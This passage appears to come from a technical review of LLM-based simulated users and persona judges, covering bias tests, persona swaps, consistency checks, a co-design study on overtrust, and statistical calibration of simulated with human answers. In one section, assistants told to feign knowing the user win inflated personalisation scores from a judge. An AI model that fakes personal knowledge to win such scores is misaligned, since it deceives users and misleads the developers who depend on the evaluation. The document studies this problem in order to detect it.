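In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulator only wrote the user's messages, and other models scored the conversations. Naous and colleagues trained simulators to do the scoring as well, and tested them on 909 conversations in which real people had worked on a document or a maths problem with an assistant and then rated it. The trained simulators' ratings correlated with the people's at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for chat models of the same sizes. The advantage was clear for the two smaller sizes but could be due to chance for the largest.

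Those simulators rated conversations that people had already held, which is the easier of the two tasks in PRISM-X. None of these studies had a trained simulator hold its own conversations in place of a particular person and then predict which assistant that person preferred. It is therefore still unknown whether training would improve on GPT-4o's correlation of 0.11.

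## Tests a simulated judge should pass before it is used

A developer can catch many of the failures described so far by testing a judge before relying on it. Most of the tests need only extra calls to the model, though one also needs people's recorded choices and another needs the target person's time.

A judge can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. Suppose a judge assumes that every engineer wants long, technical answers. It picks the same answer regardless of which one it sees first, changes its choice when a florist's persona replaces the engineer's, and describes the engineer's taste the same way in every questionnaire. But it is wrong about every engineer who likes short answers, and the only way to find that mistake is to compare its choices with those of real engineers.

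### Reorder the options

One test is to show the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders, and measure how often it picks the same position both times, and therefore a different answer. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports this share, the swap-flip rate, for four models that each compared 1,200 pairs without personas. When the models had to pick a winner, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

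When a judge that can declare ties sees the same two responses in both orders, a tie both times is consistent, but a tie in one order and a winner in the other is a disagreement. Counting only the cases where the winner switches makes a judge that often declares ties look more consistent than it is.

Position bias should be checked on each question separately. The first answer can win about half the time overall even when a judge is biased, because a bias towards the first answer on some questions can offset a bias towards the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the answer shown first on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance. Yet the paper reports a significant position bias on 24 of the 29 questions when each is tested individually.

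Judges that give ratings need the same test with the scale reversed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer options moved a small model's average answers by about a fifth of the scale. The study then used the reversed order for half of its samples, which balances the effect of order on the averages.

### Replace the persona

One test compares the judge's choices on the same pairs when it is given the target person's persona, no persona, and somebody else's persona. If its choices hardly change, the persona has little effect. If they change but match the person's real choices just as often, the persona affects the judge's choices without making them more accurate. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested came close to failing, since demographics alone worked almost as well as the full persona.

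*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) shows how much personas can change a simulation's results. In a simulation of clinical-trial screening, removing the persona descriptions cut the association between a reviewer's profession and their priorities from 0.928 to 0.063, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another simulation, removing the personas reversed the ranking of two versions of a client contract, though the prompts also differed in other ways. Neither result shows that the personas made the simulation more accurate. An association of 0.928 means that profession almost determined a reviewer's priorities, which could reflect a stereotype as easily as a real difference between professions.

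The choice of replacement matters too. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort news articles into 15 categories, given six earlier articles from the same user's history. They then changed only the history.

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
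| None | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowers the score by 10.1 points, but this is weaker evidence of personalisation than it appears, because a random user also reads or writes about different subjects. When the researchers gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, the gap between the user's own history and a random one was still 8.7 points. A random history also scored 5.3 points lower than no history, so about half of the 10.1-point drop came from misleading information rather than from any benefit of the right history. With matched articles from other users, the gap was only 0.9 points.

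Testing the same model without a history can overstate how much the history helps. When a model trained with histories was tested without one, its score fell by 4.8 points, but a model trained without histories scored only 2.3 points below the one given the user's own history. Most persona judges receive no such training, but a prompt written around a persona may also work badly once the persona is removed, so the fair comparison is with a prompt written for a judge without a persona.

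Romanova and colleagues also recommend testing on new users. For users in the training data, using their own history beat using a similar user's by 3.2 points. For new users, the advantage was only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance.

A developer should therefore swap in the persona of someone similar, such as a person of the same age and occupation who asks about the same subjects. If the persona consists of past choices, *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer method, which replaces one record at a time with another user's record from a similar situation. The replacements are selected without looking at what either user did. A record counts as personal to the extent that it helps more than its replacements, but only if the whole profile also beats an empty one. Without that condition, a harmful profile could look good because its replacements were even worse.

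The gain should grow as the judge is given more of the right person's data. When He and colleagues ran the swap, an annotator's own examples had a negligible advantage with one example, and the advantage grew as more were added.

It also helps to measure accuracy separately for unusual people. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), models with no information about a user predict average privacy behaviour, so they do best on typical users and badly on people more careful with their data. An average over all users can hide whether a persona improves predictions for the few who need it.

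*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) proposes changing one trait and checking that the judge's choices about other traits stay the same, because replacing the whole persona doesn't show which part of it the judge used. For instance, a persona might describe someone who is careful with money and doesn't mind whether answers are formal. If the developer changes only the attitude to money, the judge should not start choosing formal answers. The persona has to mention formality for this to be a fair test, since otherwise the judge may reasonably infer a preference from the other traits.

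### Add answers that only sound personal

An assistant can write "knowing how much you value your mornings" without knowing anything about the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested whether a judge mistakes this kind of writing for real personalisation. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 prompts under three instructions, none of which contained any facts about a user. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored the answers for quality and for personalisation, once without a description of the user and once with a persona.

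| Instruction to the assistant | Quality | Personalisation, no user description | Personalisation, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| Write warmly | 7.62 | 3.92 | 1.10 |
| Pretend to know the user well | 6.46 | 8.89 | 1.78 |

(The scale ran from 1 to 10, so the judge must sometimes have given a 0.)

When an assistant pretended to know the user, its personalisation score rose by seven points and the quality of its answers fell. Giving the judge a persona reduced the increase to about one point, so the judge did detect that the answers had little to do with this person. But the score still more than doubled, and a developer comparing the two assistants by score would pick the one that pretended. Answer quality also affected personalisation scores. Answers from a much smaller model scored 16% to 30% lower, although neither model knew anything about the user.

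A developer can run this test on a judge that chooses between answers by adding a familiar tone but no useful content to some plain answers, then checking whether the judge starts to prefer them. Some real users may like that tone, so the developer should compare the judge's choices with people's. GPT-5.2's preference for answers that used the ChatGPT users' stored facts may be a related error, though those facts were real.

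Spohn and colleagues' remedy, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, is a way of scoring assistants so that the judge's tastes cancel out:

1. Each simulated user has a writing style, such as enthusiastic or anxious, which shows in their messages.
2. A random draw links each writing style to a preference about answers. In one run, enthusiastic users might like persuasive answers, and in another they might dislike them. The assistant never sees the links.
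3. The judge rates how persuasive an answer is, and does not rate how personal it is.
4. The rating counts as positive if this user likes persuasive answers and negative if they dislike them.

Suppose the judge rates everything as persuasive and scores a generic answer 8. That counts as +8 when the user is drawn to like persuasion and −8 when the user is drawn to dislike it. Each happens half the time, so the answer averages 0 over many draws, however biased the judge is. An assistant that has worked out the preference might score 9 when the user likes persuasion and 3 when the user doesn't, for an average of (9 − 3) / 2, or 3. Sounding personal or relying on a stereotype about enthusiastic people doesn't help, because the draw is as likely to contradict the stereotype as to confirm it.

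In the experiments, two versions of Qwen-3.5-27B without personalisation were about even, with 1.04 wins per loss. The best personalisation method reached 1.79, and an assistant given the user's strongest preference reached 2.88. All the users were synthetic, with deliberately arbitrary preferences. The benchmark can therefore show that an assistant learns preferences from evidence, but a persona judge that scores well on it might still be poor at predicting what real enthusiastic people like.

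### Ask for the same preference in different ways

Spohn and colleagues chose their judge partly by asking it two opposite questions: how well an answer shows a trait, and how well it avoids it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two scores should add up to about 11. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding test that uses money.

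They gave a model a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a short trip but still cares about price. They then asked two kinds of question. One was the most this user would pay for a particular flight. The other described two flights with their prices and asked how much the price of flight B would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them. The answers should satisfy this equation:

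price change for B = (most the user would pay for B − price of B) − (most the user would pay for A − price of A)

Suppose flight A takes eight hours and costs $300, and flight B takes five hours and costs $360. The model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for A and $500 for B. A is then worth $100 more than it costs and B $140 more, so B is the better deal by $40. When asked directly how much B's price would have to change to make the two flights equally attractive to the user, the model should answer that it would have to rise by $40. If it answers that the price would have to fall by $20, the two results differ by $60, or 18% of the flights' average price, and lead to different recommendations.

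Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each. For each user description, they found the item values that best explained all the answers and measured the typical remaining error. The table gives this error in dollars and as a share of the average price, then how often the two kinds of question gave clearly different results and how often they clearly favoured different options.

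| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels (per night) | Clearly different | Choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 64.6% | 4.2% |
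| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The models were usually inconsistent, but only occasionally by enough to change the choice. A $15 error on a flight matters little if one flight is much better than the other, but it matters more when a program uses the dollar figures themselves, for example to decide how much to bid.

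The hotel errors are not directly comparable with the others. The hotel questions included odd offers, such as a half-star room for $1,000. The hotel fit was also stricter, because it used three room values to explain 23 answers, whereas the flight fit used 19 values to explain 38.

Repeating the questions would not remove these errors, because repetition averages out random variation between runs, while the remaining gap comes from how the model responds to each kind of question. In a smaller check, the researchers split a change in flight time or apartment size into steps and added up the model's answers. For all six models, the total was further from the direct answer for the whole change with 8 or 16 steps than with 2.

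People are inconsistent about prices too, so a sensible pass mark would be how inconsistent real people are on the same questions. Ford and colleagues did not ask any people those questions. They stress that their model of preferences requires consistency, but that consistency does not show that the values are the user's own.

A judge of chatbot answers can take a simpler version of the test. The judge scores each answer separately as this user would, then says which one the user would prefer. The preferred answer should be the one with the higher score. This version can't check the size of the gap between the scores in the same way, because a point on a rating scale has no fixed value as a dollar does.

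### Compare what the persona claims with what it chooses

A model playing someone who claims to like frank criticism should choose frank answers. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of agreement between self-description and behaviour for six personality traits, including assertiveness and intellectual curiosity. Each simulated person described themselves in an 18-item questionnaire, chose what to do in 30 everyday situations, and answered 18 open questions about their behaviour. The choices had fixed scores, and another model graded the open answers. Using two formats makes it less likely that agreement comes from the wording of one questionnaire.

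The researchers also used votes on a personality website as outside ratings of 75 famous people and fictional characters. The table shows the average correlation across people.

| Simulated behaviour | With the simulation's own questionnaire | With outside ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in situations | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Open answers | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The simulations' questionnaire answers and behaviour agreed with each other much better than with the outside ratings. Part of the gap may come from the votes, which are a rough measure of personality and cover only broad traits. But the same model produced both the answers and the behaviour, so its general tendencies could make them agree even when the persona is wrong.

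Zhang, Tan and colleagues checked for such habits by trying to match each simulation's behaviour to the right questionnaire out of 75. The best match was correct 15% of the time for choices in situations and 10% of the time for open answers, compared with 1.3% by chance, so the simulations were distinguishable, but not sharply.

The test can also favour the wrong persona. Simulations of ordinary chatbot users were generally more consistent when given an extracted profile than when given the original conversation. A profile may make the relevant facts easier to use, but it may also leave out the contradictions that made the person hard to simulate. A developer who chose a persona format by consistency alone could end up with a persona that is simpler than the real person.

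### Ask the target person to review it

The person being simulated can spot mistakes that no automatic test would find. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped build agents to represent their views on household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an hour-long interview, each person corrected their description, answered three test questions and reviewed the agent's answers to the same questions. If an answer was far off, the person's comments went into the description and the agent tried again.

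The corrections were often useful. One participant added a health condition that made turning down the heating risky, and another explained that she would rather be cold than replace her beautiful windows. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

Fell then asked the participants and their agents new questions separately. Some agents took the same side as their person on every question, and others on almost none. The agents expressed strong opinions more often than people did, and never chose "neither", though people sometimes did. On a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. People worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents focused on the benefits to the electricity grid.

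Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons for the misplaced confidence. The interview let an agent try again after a bad answer, so most participants eventually saw theirs succeed. People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as personal (the Barnum effect) and to value things they helped to make. Participants also saw only their own agent, so they couldn't notice that all the agents sounded alike. The agents did best on questions where people agreed with one another, and knowing the individual matters least for those questions.

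Some participants also shifted their views towards their agent's answers. One had opposed automatic control of appliances, but after reading the agent's answer he decided that he objected only to control by other companies. He may have understood his own view better, or the agent may have changed it. Either way, his later agreement is poor evidence that the agent had predicted his view.

With 12 participants and an unfamiliar subject, the study can't show how common overtrust is. Some disagreements on the new questions may also have arisen because people changed their minds, which the study couldn't check because nobody answered the same questions twice. But the risk is easy to reduce. People should answer each question before seeing the simulation's answer, and none of the questions should have been used to correct the persona. A developer could also mix in answers from a simulation of someone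 else. If people approve of those just as often, their approval is weak evidence that the judge represents their preferences.

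## Combining simulated judgments with fewer human ones

Even a judge that passes these tests makes mistakes, so a developer who can afford to ask 100 users but not 10,000 may want to keep the real answers and add simulated ones. Whether this helps depends on how the developer combines the two.

### Why simulated answers are not extra people

Suppose 100 people rate a new product, and the developer adds ratings from 10,000 simulated customers and averages all 10,100. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be off, is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. It is 0.1 standard deviations for the 100 people and appears to be 0.01 for all 10,100 ratings, so the combined average looks ten times as precise.

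That formula assumes that the errors in the answers are independent and so tend to cancel out, but answers from one model share errors. If the model rates the product higher than people do, collecting ten thousand ratings won't correct the error. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the participants' by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations across the 164 outcomes. An error of that size would put the combined average off by about 35 times its apparent standard error, and the average from the 100 people alone would almost certainly have been more accurate.

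From the same figure, we can calculate how many people would match the twins' accuracy. If σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, the average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The squared error of the twins' average is (0.352σ)², or 0.124σ². These are equal when n is 1/0.124, so the twins' average is about as accurate as that of eight random people, however many twins answer. Eight is a slight overestimate, because a few large gaps raise the average squared error more than they raise the average gap.

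Better models raise this limit, but not by much. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. On 961 older questions, the models were worth 6 to 23 people, with GPT-6 Astra at 21 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 23. The range rose to 7 to 49 on 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, partly because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better.

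Using several models hardly helps. If their errors had been unrelated, the 16 models together would have been as informative as 207 people on the older questions, but they were only as informative as 25. Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right, because when the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

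A simulated result can still be useful if the developer gives it the weight of a small poll:

combined result = (n × human result + r × simulated result) / (n + r)

Here r is the number of people whose answers would be as informative as the simulation. With 100 people and an r of 23, the simulated result gets 23/123 of the weight, or 19%, no matter how many simulated answers it includes. Bang and colleagues estimated the weights on some surveys and tested them on others. Adding simulated results made 5 people as informative as 29, and 100 people as informative as 123. But r is an average over many questions. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and on questions like those, the combined result may be less accurate than the human result alone.

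### Checking a judge or correcting it

Another common approach is to test the model against people on some questions and, if it does well, use it alone on others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this heuristic validation in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They consider it useful for exploring ideas but too weak to confirm a finding. They cite a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

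High accuracy on individual judgments isn't enough either, because the remaining errors may be related to what is being studied. A judge that slightly overestimates how much engineers like technical answers will exaggerate the difference between engineers and everyone else. In a simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

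The alternative, statistical calibration, requires some human answers to the new question and uses them to correct the simulated ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known form of calibration is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023. For averages, it is the same calculation as the difference estimator, an older method in survey statistics. Suppose, using the ChatGPT study as an example, that a developer wants to know how often users would prefer the answer with memory.

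1. The judge chooses between the answers in many pairs that no user has judged. Say it picks the memory answer in 70% of 10,000 new pairs.
2. The judge also chooses in the pairs that users did judge. GPT-5.2 picked the memory answer in 67.2% of those and the users in 45.0%, so the judge was 22.2 points too high.
3. The developer subtracts this error from the first result, which gives 70 − 22.2, or 47.8%.

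As a formula:

corrected average = simulated average on new cases + (human average − simulated average on the judged cases)

The judge's bias, however large, cancels out on average as long as the judged cases and the new ones come from the same population and the judge was not trained on the human answers used in the calculation.

Removing bias does not guarantee a more precise estimate. The 47.8% can also be calculated as the users' 45.0% plus 2.8 points, the difference between the judge's results on the new pairs and on the old ones. Adding those points assumes that the users happened to see pairs in which memory was less appealing than usual. The adjustment makes sense only if the judge can predict in which pairs users like the memory answer, because otherwise the 2.8 points are noise.

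Later versions of the method therefore use a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on new cases − simulated average on judged cases)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. The best weight depends on how strongly the judge's choices correlate with the users' across pairs. The users' rate (45.0%), the judge's rate (67.2%) and their agreement (58.1%) imply a correlation of about 0.21, if all three describe the same judgments. The best weight would then be about 0.22, and the estimate would be 45.6%. With the full correction, the variance of the estimate would be about 50% higher than with the users' answers alone.

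### How many people a correlation can replace

With the best weight and an unlimited supply of simulated answers, the variance of the estimate falls by the square of the correlation, ρ². This is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions account for, so the human sample only has to deal with the remaining 1 − ρ². The n human answers are then as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) would be without the judge. If there are only N simulated answers, the reduction is smaller:

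best-case variance reduction = ρ² / (1 + n/N)

A correlation of 0.26 between the simulated judge's answers and human answers reduces the variance of the combined estimate by at most 0.26 × 0.26, or 6.8%. Since 1 / (1 − 0.068) is 1.07, adding the judge helps at most as much as collecting about 7% more human answers.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* to ask how much of a planned sample simulated answers could replace. A study can omit a share of its participants without losing precision only if the squared correlation, ρ², exceeds that share. Omitting 10% requires a correlation above about 0.32 (√0.10), and omitting half requires one above about 0.71 (√0.50).

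| Correlation | Equivalent increase in human answers | Share of the human sample it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.21 (GPT-5.2 and the ChatGPT users) | 5% | 4% |
| 0.26 | 7% | 7% |
| 0.32 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.71 | 100% | 50% |

A correlation just above the threshold requires many simulated answers. Suppose a study planned for 1,000 people has reached only 900. With a correlation of 0.50, simulated answers for 600 more people would make up the difference, but with a correlation of 0.35, the study would need simulated answers for 4,000 more. Each simulated answer needs the persona of someone from the same population. If each persona requires a two-hour interview, asking 100 more people the original question would be much cheaper.

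Small samples create another problem, because the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few human answers. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when the weighted estimate is better than the human average alone. For normally distributed answers, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 people and 0.10 for 102. Below that threshold, estimating the weight adds more error than the predictions remove.

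Prediction-powered inference increases the effective human sample by a percentage, while treating the simulation as a small poll increases it by a fixed number of people. If the correlation is 0.26 and the model is worth 23 people, the two methods would give the same gain at about 320 human answers. Below that number, the small-poll method would be better, provided the developer can accept some remaining bias on each question.

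### Twelve experiments with digital twins

Wang and colleagues checked whether existing digital twins reach the necessary correlations. They used 12 classic psychology experiments from *Twin-2K-500* and the GPT-4.1-mini twins released with it. Each experiment compares answers under two conditions, such as two wordings of the same question.

The correlation here must be measured within each condition. If both people and twins give higher ratings under one wording, their answers will correlate across the whole experiment even if the twins' answers don't predict how individuals differ. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted each condition's average before calculating the correlation. The table shows six of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

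| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Selling price compared with buying price | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

The framing experiment describes the same choice in terms of gains or losses. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but their answers contained almost no information about how participants in the same condition differed from one another. The twins therefore could not have replaced even one participant, which a comparison of averages alone would miss. In the experiment on proportion dominance, which compares a benefit described as 98% with one described as 500 lives, the twins had the highest correlation of all but got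 the direction of the effect wrong.

The median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the 12 correlations were below 0.10. At the median correlation, even an unlimited number of twins would help less than adding 0.1% more participants.

The researchers then hid some of the human answers and tested whether the twins' answers could restore the lost precision. They kept 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the participants and repeated each test 500 times. With the studies at their real size, the twins' answers never restored the lost precision, even when only 10% of the participants were missing. Restoring it in that case would have required a correlation of about 0.32, but the highest was 0.26.

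With 114 of the 128 participants, replacing the other 14 with simulated judgments appeared feasible in 17.8% of repetitions for proportion dominance, 3.0% for myside bias and at most 1.0% for the rest. Many of these successes were probably luck, since a small sample can make a correlation look higher than it is. In the apparently successful repetitions for proportion dominance, the variance fell by only 2.9% on average, but making up for the 14 missing people requires a reduction of about 11%.

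### Older and newer models

The twins may have done badly because personality tests and demographics have little to do with framing or anchoring. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study in which an obvious trait, political party, matters a great deal. In the original study, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on warmth and humanity and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side overestimated the other's prejudice and dehumanization by 24 to 38 points across four measures.

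Six models simulated these participants from their party, ideology and demographic details. The error in the table is the average distance from the four human results. The correlation is again calculated within groups.

| Model | Error in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.111 |
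| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.0 | 0.195 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 | 0.187 |

The newer model in each family was closer to the human averages. Its correlation was also higher than the older model's for GPT and Llama, but slightly lower for Qwen. GPT-5.4 had the highest correlation, which would help as much as adding at most about 5% more participants, but both Qwen models predicted the averages better. A developer who picked the model with the most accurate averages would therefore not have picked the one that could most reduce the number of human answers needed.

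### Why a correction may not transfer

It is tempting to measure a judge's error once and reuse the correction for other users. The calculation looks almost the same:

estimate for new group = simulated average for new group + (human average − simulated average) in old group

The judge's error in one group can be used to correct its estimates for another only if the error is the same in both. Suppose the judge overestimates the appeal of personalised answers by 20 points among office workers and by 5 among students. Subtracting 20 points from the students' estimate would make it 15 points too low.

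Wang and colleagues applied corrections from the study of partisans to 1,387 Democrats and Republicans in *Twin-2K-500*. Nobody had asked these people the questions about the parties, so the accuracy of the results is unknown. But the researchers could measure how much the estimates varied across different small samples of the original human answers. When they estimated the weight from 115 answers, the estimates from all six models varied more than those from the human answers alone. The variance increased by 7.6% for GPT-5.4 and roughly quadrupled for Llama 4 Scout.

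An error in the weight changes the estimate more when the populations differ, because the method multiplies the weight by the difference between the two simulated averages. Within one population this difference is usually small. If the weight is off by 0.3, the estimate moves by 0.6 points when the averages are 2 points apart, but by 12 points when they are 40 points apart because the populations differ. A weight calculated from all the original participants reduced the variance for every model, by up to 6.9%, but a developer trying to collect fewer human answers would not have that many.

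In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested the problem on ratings of chatbot conversations. In one test, human safety ratings covered conversations with a single type of harm, while the goal was to estimate ratings of conversations with several. The raters' demographics also differed from the target population's, and some ratings were missing. The 95% confidence intervals from weighted prediction-powered inference contained the true average in only 1% of trials.

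Their own method gives more weight to human ratings from people and conversations like those in the target population, and it trains a model to predict human ratings from the persona judge's ratings and other information about the rater and the conversation. The estimate is valid if either adjustment is good enough. In the same test, the method's intervals contained the true average 86% of the time. Across three datasets, they did so 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the standard method. The tests were partly artificial, and in one, GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same conversation alike in the sampled and target populations. If this is false, the developer needs new ratings from the target population.

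### Where calibration has saved human answers

When the populations match, the savings have mostly been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used 100 human answers to correct simulated answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the average answers from four simulation methods had mean errors of 35% to 86% over the three questions. Correction with a tuned weight on the simulated answers reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. The largest gain came from a diet simulation based on people's earlier answers, which improved precision as much as adding 14% more human answers.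 On the other two questions, the gain was at most 6%. The tuned weights averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected results came mostly from the 100 people. Using the full correction instead reduced precision as much as losing 32% to 43% of those people would have.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting it. The error in the average was smallest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. The correction answers must be separate from the training answers, because a model will seem more accurate than it is on answers it has learned from.

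Statistical models trained on survey answers may be a better source of predictions than language models. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tried to improve estimates for 83 health and opinion questions, using census data on over three million people. On average, adding predictions from the statistical models helped as much as collecting about 7% to 12% more human answers, compared with less than 3% for the best language models. Language models are more useful for new questions, which have no past answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 answers.

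Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who has collected enough human answers to estimate the model's error reliably may no longer need the model. The model is most useful when human answers are expensive and a small gain in precision matters.

Bang and colleagues found a larger reduction in the number of human responses needed when the prompt included real survey results. On weekly US poll questions, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as answers from 31 people without real results, and about 50 people when the prompt included results for half of the survey's other questions. The gain was greatest for subgroups, such as young voters. Without real results, the model's prediction for a subgroup was as informative as answers from 27 of its members. This rose to 163 when the prompt included the overall result for the same question.

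Much of that increase comes from the same kind of correction. The model predicted results for both the subgroup and everyone. Adding the difference between these predictions to the real overall result was worth 116 people, because most of the model's error was the same in both predictions and cancelled out. A developer could similarly ask real users which chatbot they prefer overall and use the simulation only to estimate how age groups differ. But most of these polls were about politics, and models may know much less about how age groups differ in the chatbot answers they prefer.

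Bang and colleagues also compared two ways to use 50 human answers per question. Asking 50 people every question and adding the model's predictions was equivalent to asking 81 people each question. Asking 100 people half of the questions and having the model predict the rest from their answers was equivalent to asking 72.

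## Using simulated preferences as training labels

Developers also use simulated choices between answers as preference labels for training chatbots, often with no human answers to correct them.

### From a choice to a trained model

Training often starts with a reward model, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

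probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that A is preferred, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. In personalised versions, the score also depends on the user, for example through a few of their earlier choices.

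*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models to simulate crowdworkers at $6 per 1,000 labels, about a fiftieth of the human price. It simulated a pool of 13 annotators rather than particular people. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) created 1,586 synthetic people from US census data. GPT-4 answered a question, then rewrote its answer to suit one of these personas. The dataset assumed that the persona preferred the rewritten answer and labeled it accordingly. GPT-4 playing the persona agreed with these labels 96% of the time. Human participants also agreed well with GPT-4, but they were imitating the personas too, so nobody checked the labels against the preferences of a real person whom a persona was meant to represent.

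*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah et al., 2024) found that personas agreed with one another too much. On nearly 90% of questions, a majority of 500 personas chose the same one of eight answers. The researchers instead built each user from ten existing reward models, weighted at random. A user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the models' scores, such as 0.7 times one model's score plus 0.3 times another's. A majority of these users chose the same answer on only about half of the questions, but the researchers do not claim that such users closely resemble real people.

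Persona labels are still in use. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) uses them to train a model that rewrites fact-checking explanations for different readers. *PLURAL* (2026) reports that a model learned people's values better from labels built from real survey answers than from labels from invented personas. But the invented personas, all connected with India, supplied only about 5,500 labels. The survey-based dataset is much larger, which may explain part of its advantage.

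### What random errors cost

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and a simulated judge predicts each person's preference correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer they prefer. A then receives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the labels. The split is 54–46 instead of 60–40, but A is still ahead.

A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. With correct labels, A's expected lead equals the 95% margin of error at about 92 labels. With the simulated labels, this takes about 600. In general, if a share *a* of the labels is correct, the lead shrinks by a factor of 2*a* − 1, and the number of labels needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(2*a* − 1)².

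| Correct labels | A 60–40 preference appears as | Labels needed, compared with perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58–42 | 1.6 times |
| 80% | 56–44 | 2.8 times |
| 70% | 54–46 | 6 times |
| 60% | 52–48 | 25 times |

Simulated labels can easily be cheap enough to make up for this. If each one cost a fiftieth as much as a perfect label, even labels that are 60% correct would give the same precision for half the total cost. Dubois and colleagues reversed 25% of their simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency, and point out that such errors leave the underlying order of preferences unchanged.

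### Why more labels don't correct a shared error

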